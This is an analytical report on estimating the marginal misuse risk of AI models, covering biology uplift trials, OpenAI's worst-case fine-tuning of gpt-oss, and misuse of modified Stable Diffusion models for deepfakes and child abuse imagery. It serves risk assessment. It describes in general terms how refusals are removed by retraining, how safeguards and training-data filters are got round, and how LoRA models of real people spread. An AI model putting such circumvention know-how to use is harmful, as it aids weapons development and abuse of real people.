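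Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Written trials already show a difference between model generations. RAND and OpenAI found no significant effect with older models, while Anthropic's ratio rose from 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Opus 4. Safeguards may explain some of the gap between RAND's result and Anthropic's, because RAND's teams used public models that refused some requests.

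Results like these go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a post by one of its co-authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Unsurprisingly, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial.

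The METR post suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. That works if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, but not for open-weight models, whose developers need the results before they publish the weights.

A trial's result also depends on how well its participants use AI. In Zhang's trial, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, which might have helped it identify what was wrong. A determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks, and other people may build tools that make a model easier to use. But Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they didn't have to hide their work. Hong's trial could therefore have underestimated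 how much AI would help a real attacker while overestimating the attacker's overall chance of success.

### No significant difference is not no effect

The laboratory trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate its main measure precisely. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put AI ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly hindering participants or helping them considerably. The interval also includes 2.53, the ratio from Anthropic's planning trial, although the two trials measured different things.

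Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the task with the most successes, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% compared with 63%. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

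Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. It still gives a more useful upper limit than "not significant" does. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, similarly concludes only that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect".

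Forecasters had expected a different result, with 12% of people succeeding without AI and 27% with it. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that much of the risk depends on things a trial of novices doesn't measure.

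### What a fixed baseline does well and badly

Anthropic measures successive models against the same baseline, people without AI, so their scores are comparable. Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53, Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 and Opus 4 scored 2.53. If the baseline were Sonnet 3.7 instead, Opus 4 would score about 1.65, well below the threshold of 2.8. Every later model might also score below the threshold if it were measured against the one before, however much the total increase over people without AI had grown.

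The fixed baseline is weak because it counts help a user could get elsewhere. Many people who couldn't use Opus 4 in May 2025 could have used another AI model instead of relying on a search engine alone. According to the METR post, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Safeguards might have kept novices from using such models for this purpose, but about 90% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite them.

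The ratio of 2.53 is weak evidence of what changed when Anthropic released Opus 4. The participants used a version without safeguards, while the public got one with new classifiers. A novice looking for help with a weapon might also have found it easier to use a less protected model from another company, in which case the release added very little risk. The trial is better evidence of how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, and therefore of how much protection it needs.

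Comparisons with both baselines can be useful. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 performed significantly better in the trials than both Google search and earlier models. Google search is the fixed baseline, while the comparison with earlier models comes closer to measuring what the release added, though it leaves out competitors' models.

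Keeping the baseline fixed is also hard. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on every device and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results, and four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI still reported using it occasionally to study. All the participants had taken a four-hour course on AI models before they were randomly assigned. As more people learn biology with a chatbot's help, a control group without AI will look less and less like the public of 2023.

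The choice of people matters as much as the choice of year. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without. The ratio, about 1.7, is lower than the one for Opus 4, partly because experts do better without help. A low ratio among experts can still matter more than a high one among novices if the AI's help turns a plan that would fail into one that works.

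### The 2023 footnote

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

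Without that footnote, a model could miss the threshold only because an equally capable model came before it. Once one model could replace the specialist, a team denied the next model could use the first and would no longer "otherwise" need a specialist. The footnote fixes the comparison in 2023, so both models meet the threshold.

The footnote does not apply to the threshold for known weapons, which succeeded the one that mattered for Opus 4. The reference to 2023 for the known-weapons threshold comes from the Opus 4 system card. A 2023 baseline also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's trial, because the best models of 2023 included GPT-4, while the trial's control group had no model. RAND's and OpenAI's results suggest that the difference is small for written plans, although their trials were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

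### Where later models stand

Anthropic has removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold that Opus 4 came close to, and has limited it to weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It now calls the corresponding abilities CB-1. Under the 2026 policy, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models with these abilities.

In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. By July 2026 it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic went further that September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones.

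Anthropic has responded mainly by controlling who gets which version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the next model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible" with its protections in place.

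## gpt-oss in 2025: comparison with models already available

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against a baseline with no AI model. In August 2025, three months after Claude Opus 4 was released, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. OpenAI compared the larger one mainly with AI models that were already available, including three that anyone could download. Kapoor and colleagues had set out the reasoning for such a comparison in February 2024.

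### Six steps from a threat to a marginal risk

Computer security specialists use threat modelling to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues adapted it into six steps for estimating what open models add to a particular kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
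4. Collect evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A researcher who shows that an open model writes convincing phishing emails tailored to one victim has described a threat, but the marginal risk depends on how many more victims criminals would reach with the model. Criminals wrote such emails before they had AI, and email filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. Researchers can't determine the number of additional victims from a sample of convincing emails.

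Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, on threats from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show a higher marginal risk, but not that the six were wrong. The gaps help explain why researchers disagreed so much. One group could show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another could reply that the same information is on the internet, and both would be right about the step they had studied.

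The framework doesn't favour open models in every case. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, because people were already doing harm with modified versions of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the new models too. That judgement assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, which is now less certain. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

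An analyst can also choose a hypothetical baseline, such as offering the same model only through a programming interface. Kapoor and colleagues say the analyst must then check how well the closed version's safeguards would work, instead of assuming it would be safe. Their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should publish a model.

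### A version trained for the worst case

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the gpt-oss tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave more weight to marginal risk than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer has little control over an open-weight model after publishing it.

Other developers had usually estimated the harm from open models by checking how often the released version refused dangerous requests. An attacker can remove those refusals by retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues built the versions they feared an attacker would build. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to stop refusing, and gave others further training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

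The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This last assumption matters for marginal risk because anyone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from the release.

Training the model to comply reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. Most of the improvement in biology came from this training and from better use of a web browser. An attacker with far less money might therefore get a good part of the same benefit, although the study doesn't estimate what a cheaper attempt would cost.

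The method does not cover richer attackers. METR (2025), which reviewed it before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Such a company may have no bad intentions, but its version could be more dangerous than any that OpenAI tested.

### What the tests found

OpenAI asked whether the worst-case versions reached the High level in its safety policy, and whether they went beyond what existing open models could do. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the first question, OpenAI compared the worst-case versions with OpenAI o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. For the second, it compared them with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

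The fine-tuned gpt-oss had the following results on four biology tests. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Against the open models | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower | Above a baseline of about 20% |
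| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Lower | Below a baseline of 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly higher | Lower | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |

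The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. The study tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card reports results for the released version. In those results, o3 ranks first on the same test, and James Zhang reads the difference as 1.2 points.

The last row supports OpenAI's argument least, because both the fine-tuned model and the original gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the competing open models. The experts who wrote the test used procedures from their own laboratory work that nobody could find online, so memorised answers were unlikely to help.

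SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests. Averaged across them, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. One test had 101 questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about five points, so a gap of 3 to 5 points on that test alone could easily be chance. The average over four tests is more reliable but still imprecise.

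The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon.

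An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines might be able to afford that. Someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably couldn't.

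OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and they believed its marginal risk was small. They called their estimates noisy and said the results were one factor in the decision to publish.

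### The rivals did not get the same training

For a skilled attacker, the relevant comparison is between the most dangerous versions they could make of gpt-oss and of a rival model. OpenAI made such a version only of gpt-oss. It tested the rival models as released, and on the one test where refusals mattered, it used prompts designed to get around them.

The effect on the gap is easy to work out. Write F for a model's score after worst-case training and D for its score as released:

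measured gap = F(gpt-oss) − D(rival)

gap for a skilled attacker = F(gpt-oss) − F(rival)

Extra training should leave the rival's best score the same or higher, so the measured gap should be at least as large as the gap would be if both models had the same training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 58 after training and a rival scores 52 as released. The measured gap is 6 points, but if the same training would lift the rival to 57, the real gap is 1. The missing training therefore makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it should, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. The rivals also had no web browser on OpenAI's own tests, which biases the comparison in the same direction.

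Wallace and colleagues made two partial corrections. They tested a commercial research tool that appears to combine DeepSeek R1 with web search, and they compared the open models with gpt-oss as released, without a browser. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

The argument is weaker for amateurs, who can't retrain models and depend on what other people post. Several open models were already online in 2025 in versions with refusals removed, but removing refusals doesn't add expert training in biology. If someone made a version of gpt-oss with that training and nobody had made one of Kimi K2, an amateur's real alternative would be the weaker model, and the measured gap would be about right.

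The argument also fails if OpenAI underestimated F(gpt-oss). The researchers admit that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They have some indirect evidence against this last possibility. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much of the biology-related data, did no better on biology tests than gpt-oss once both had stopped refusing to answer.

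### Substitutes that the study left out

SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it tested neither. The independent evidence shows gpt-oss somewhat ahead of the only open model it was compared with. The evidence that other open models had caught up comes from OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and added those two models when they appeared partway through the work. It then cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, it would have measured a larger marginal risk for the same model. Marginal risk always depends on which models are already available, so the result applies only to August 2025. The baseline had moved again by 2026, when Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models on a test of exploit development, as The Decoder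 reports.

In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it didn't measure what gpt-oss added to the open models already available. OpenAI's case there rests on absolute capability. If no model can carry out the simulated attacks, it matters less which one is ahead. But for a misuser who wants to avoid monitoring, o3 can't replace a model that runs on their own computer. In biology, too, the version of o3 that OpenAI used never refuses and isn't available to the public. OpenAI meant it as an upper limit on what someone might extract from the closed model with clever prompts.

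An outside reviewer suggested a more direct test, in which OpenAI would estimate how well someone could do by using closed models where they answered and an open model where they refused. This would have measured what gpt-oss added for a person who already had every other model, including any advantage of using two models together over using either alone. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, which were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The reason is sound, but it also reveals a limit of the whole comparison, because an existing model that answers the stand-in may refuse the real request, and the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

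### Points on a test are not probabilities of harm

The gpt-oss study doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed or how much harm they would do. A lead of 3 to 5 points on a biology test could therefore mean a large increase in risk or no increase.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a model's test score equals the attacker's chance of completing each one. With a model that scores 60%, the attacker succeeds 7.8% of the time. With one that scores 64%, the attacker succeeds 10.7% of the time, so a four-point lead raises the chance of success by more than a third. But if there is also a sixth step that requires hands-on skill, and the attacker always fails it, the chance of success is zero with either model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no clear difference to whether novices finished the work, suggests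 that this is plausible.

Equal scores don't guarantee equal risk either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and how often they make things up. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that more people can run has more potential misusers, even if its answers are no better than another model's.

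### A baseline that nobody had checked

The developers of the rival models had published no comparable worst-case testing that Wallace and colleagues could use. Once those models were public, they became part of the baseline and lowered the marginal risk of later releases. A careless release can therefore make a later, more careful one look harmless.

The comparison also doesn't show how high the baseline risk is. If a retrained Kimi K2 could already give novices serious help with a weapon, gpt-oss might add very little to a situation that was already unacceptable. The comparison would look the same if all the models were safe. Wallace and colleagues recognised a related danger, that many small releases could add up, and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

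OpenAI checked gpt-oss against its High threshold, but outsiders can't fully assess that check. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Yet METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI's judgement of o3 therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which covered published laboratory procedures. METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for High and justify them. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it has thresholds fixed in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

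METR's review is useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI to approve its account. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, and says this didn't change its conclusions. Of its six most urgent recommendations, METR counts five as implemented and the one about thresholds as partly addressed.

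### The study against the six steps

| Step | What the study provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A detailed description of the person who modifies the model | Who would then use it, and for which attack |
| Existing risk | Scores of models already available | How many people try, and how often they succeed |
| Existing defences | Nothing | For example, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA |
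| Evidence of marginal risk | Comparisons with three open models and o3 in biology | Open models in cybersecurity, and rivals with the same training |
| Ease of defence | A general call for research and investment | Any estimate of how well new defences would work, or of how gpt-oss would help defenders |
| Uncertainty | A frank list of limitations, and margins of error | How far each limitation could change the conclusion |

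The study doesn't address the third step and barely addresses the fifth. It is strongest on the fourth, where Kapoor and colleagues had found so little evidence in earlier work. Wallace and colleagues didn't set out to make OpenAI's final judgement about the release, so the gaps are not all failings of their paper, but they limit what anyone can infer from it. The tests support the claim that gpt-oss was not much more capable in biology than the open models already available. To conclude that the marginal risk was small, a reader also has to assume that people would misuse the models in similar ways and that defences would work equally well against each.

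### What later proposals would require

Two proposals from 2026 would fill some of these gaps. James Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis before they see the data. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These matter because a group with five years and its own laboratory presents a different risk from one person with a weekend, even if both use the same model. OpenAI was fairly specific about the attacker's skill and money, but less so about the other attributes.

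Zhang also notes that marginal comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Retraining every rival model was too much work for OpenAI. But if each developer published a worst-case score when it released an open model, the next developer could use those scores and retrain only its own model.

In a framework published by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues call for worst-case retraining and a comparison with existing models, both of which OpenAI carried out in 2025. They also want full access to the weights for auditors, a new round of testing whenever the training data, the model's tools or the form of release changes materially, and a regular review of the combined risk added by successive releases.

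Tse and colleagues also judge a release by the defences of the society that receives it. The same model might be acceptable where laboratories check DNA orders and software companies fix flaws quickly, but not where they don't. This approach would account for defences that the gpt-oss study leaves out, although it has no formula for measuring them and relies on overall judgement.

Under their scheme, a developer publishes the weights in full only if the remaining risk, including the risk from modified versions, is broadly acceptable. If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer can release the model in stages or give access only to vetted users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer withholds it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, letting selected security partners test the model before it published the weights. A developer that does this can also use limited access as a new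 baseline for assessing how much risk full publication adds.

One part of the framework reintroduces the problem that the rest is meant to solve. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, an open model of the same ability would qualify for less testing, even though people could do just as much harm with it.

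## Stable Diffusion: harm through modified versions

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions, in August 2022. Outsiders soon began retraining it, and within months people were using modified versions to make sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. Modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The risk attributed to the 2022 release therefore depends mostly on whether the account includes modified versions that Stability AI didn't make.

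### From the training data to the user

People made fake sexual images long before 2022, but photo editing took skill and the early AI tools were slow or unconvincing. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could produce a nearly photographic image from a sentence. OpenAI kept the model closed, removed sexual images from its training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious users. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. When Stable Diffusion came out four months later, amateurs who wanted to make such images had no good substitute for it, so its marginal risk was substantial even against a moving baseline.

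(Keeping a model closed isn't enough by itself. In January 2026 Grok, xAI's closed model, produced 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour. Its operator could at least restrict it afterwards, and did so in part.)

Several other parties stood between Stable Diffusion's training data and the people who misused it, and most of them could have prevented something.

| Link | What happened | Who could have prevented what |
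|---|---|---|
| Training data | LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, included sexual images and some child abuse material | LAION could have screened it better, and Stability AI could have screened it again |
| Base model | Stability AI published weights that could produce explicit images | Stability AI could have filtered the data, tested for misuse or delayed open release |
| Modified versions | Individuals trained versions to depict real people or sexual content | The modifiers could have declined to make or share them |
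| Hosting sites | Civitai and Hugging Face distributed the versions | The sites could have refused them or removed them faster |
| Apps | Dozens of services let people with no technical skill make the images | Operators could have refused, and payment companies could have cut them off |
| Users | People made and shared the images | Police and courts could deter some of them, mostly after the harm |

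LAION had removed known abuse images by automated matching, but David Thiel of Stanford found in December 2023 that some remained. LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion came out. This didn't change the models already trained on the original, which, as Kamachee and colleagues point out, people were still using.

As precautions, Stability AI ran a beta test, attached a licence and supplied a filter for explicit images. But nobody can enforce a licence on people who run a model at home, and they could switch the filter off. Stability AI didn't report any testing for this kind of misuse.

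Early misuse mostly involved celebrities. In September 2022, a month after the release, researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model to depict a particular subject from a few pictures. This made anyone with photographs online a possible target. Most people who modify the model now use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some creators had used as few as 20 photographs, and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

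Civitai, the most popular site for sharing such models, prohibited sexual depictions of real people but accepted models that could produce them, as long as the sample images were innocuous. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulation and payment companies, it banned models of real people altogether. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months.

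The known rescue covered only about a seventh of the more than 34,000 such models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024, so it doesn't prove that bans are futile. But another site archives Civitai's models, and nobody knows how many private copies exist. Companies that run open models for customers can also see which models people use, so Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers work with them on monitoring.

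### What researchers have counted

Hawkins and colleagues report 34,439 deepfake models on Civitai, with 14,908,183 downloads, from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They included every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", whatever base model it used, so the totals aren't for Stable Diffusion alone.

Downloads are also an imprecise measure of harm. One person may download a model and never use it, while another makes thousands of images with it, and some of the images won't be sexual. About 14.5% of the models carried the tag "sexy", though Civitai's rules gave creators a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The study couldn't count models that people didn't share.

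To compare base models, Hawkins and colleagues labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They found that 810 of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants were made to depict identifiable people, compared with 1,271 of the 4,358 variants of Flux, an open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 96% of these deepfake models targeted women.

Much of the evidence on child sexual abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds such material online and has it removed. In September 2023 its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI generated child pornography content*. Twelve analysts then spent 87.5 hours assessing the 11,108 that might be criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023)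 reports that 2,978 of them broke UK law, and that 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them as real abuse images.

DailyAI's *Deep fake images of child sex abuse are rising, says new report* quotes the Foundation's technology chief as saying that Stable Diffusion was the main tool forum members discussed. This is fairly direct evidence of a link to Stable Diffusion, but forum discussions don't establish which model produced each image.

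Later figures depend heavily on the unit counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives the number of images and videos, while The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | +14% |
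| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | more than 260-fold |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts confirmed 6,310 illegal still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise in videos is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, because people make videos mostly with other models.

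These counts include only material that analysts found and recognised as AI-generated. Analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026). Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so analysts may be missing a growing share of AI-generated images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small part of the abuse material its analysts deal with.

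In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software.

There is strong evidence that people have widely misused modified image models. But nobody has estimated how many of the resulting images would exist if Stability AI had kept its model closed.

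### A safer successor that few people used

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the original. For this version, it used an automatic classifier to score the training images for adult content and left out those with high scores. The filter was imperfect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers later got explicit images out of the new model. Even so, users complained that it was poor at generating sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles.

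Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants on Civitai tagged for sexual or otherwise explicit content. The last column below is calculated from their ratios.

| Base model | Sexual images in training data | Variants tagged explicit | Ratio of explicit to other variants | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Mostly removed | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
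| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer explicit variants than version 1, mostly because people built so little on version 2. It also had about 80 times fewer variants of every other kind, so explicit variants became only about two and a half times rarer relative to the rest. The filter may itself have driven people away, though the complaints about celebrities and artists suggest that it wasn't the only reason.

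Many users stayed with the older version 1.5, which still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025. Version 2 therefore added very little misuse risk but also prevented very little misuse, because anyone who disliked it could keep using version 1.5. A safer release reduces existing harm only if people switch to it from the less safe one, so it has to be better at what they want.

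After the complaints, Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual images for Stable Diffusion XL. Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument the company could have made, that the new model would add no risk because version 1 was already widely available. They point out that many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a modest obstacle might stop. They also cite research finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

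The piracy research is better evidence for stricter hosting sites than for safer new models, since it concerns access to things that already exist. Flux is a closer test of whether safer new models would help. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, even though Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. By December, deepfake versions of Flux in the hand-labelled sample had 721,705 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,049 for Stable Diffusion over a much longer period. Some users were switching from Stable Diffusion, but the number of new models rose as well, so the older model was evidently not a full substitute. A later developer can therefore avoid giving the same misusers a better tool, even though it can't undo an earlier release.

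### Whether filtering makes modification costlier

Creţu and colleagues tested a different filter, one that removes pictures of children from the training data so that a model can't combine them with sexual content. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for that combination, and trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would miss millions of pictures of children.

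With prompts alone, an attacker needed at most 12 attempts to get the stand-in picture from a filtered model, though the children looked at least six years older. After a little further training of the filtered model, the attacker needed roughly as few attempts as with the unfiltered one. This training worked even when the filter had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting ordinary subjects, such as playgrounds and mothers.

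This is consistent with the evidence from Stable Diffusion 2, which concerns what thousands of people chose to do, whereas Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person could do. A filter may put off people who want a model that works immediately but not stop anyone willing to retrain it.

But people who want a finished model can download one that somebody else has retrained. The celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each. If filtering adds ten hours to a modifier's work and 430 people use the result, the extra effort comes to less than a minute and a half per user. Filtering therefore works much better if hosting sites also remove the modified versions.

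Filtering seems more durable for complex technical knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering out material on an entire field of science or engineering can durably limit a text model, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. This is likely because a model can relearn a simple concept from a few examples but needs far more material to relearn virology. Results vary even in technical fields, and OpenAI found little benefit from filtering in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

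Developers can filter training data with little extra computing power. One method for text used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training, an approach called unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method for image models that resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images. But Bengio and colleagues report that other researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

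A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence by itself. Alibaba's report on its open video model Wan 2.1 contains one sentence about such filtering. Yet among search results for ten open video models on Civitai and an archive of it, the Wan 2 family accounted for 62% of the explicit results and 41% of the others. None of the ten developers reported testing how its model behaved after harmful retraining.

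### Three places to draw the boundary

The simplest system boundary includes only the model as released. A developer can test that model in advance, and the assessment excludes other people's work. For Stable Diffusion 1, however, this boundary excludes all the modified versions and therefore most of the observed harm. It also counts a filter in Stability AI's favor even though users could switch it off. Developers judged this way have little reason to clean their training data, because they can get an equally good assessment by adding a removable filter.

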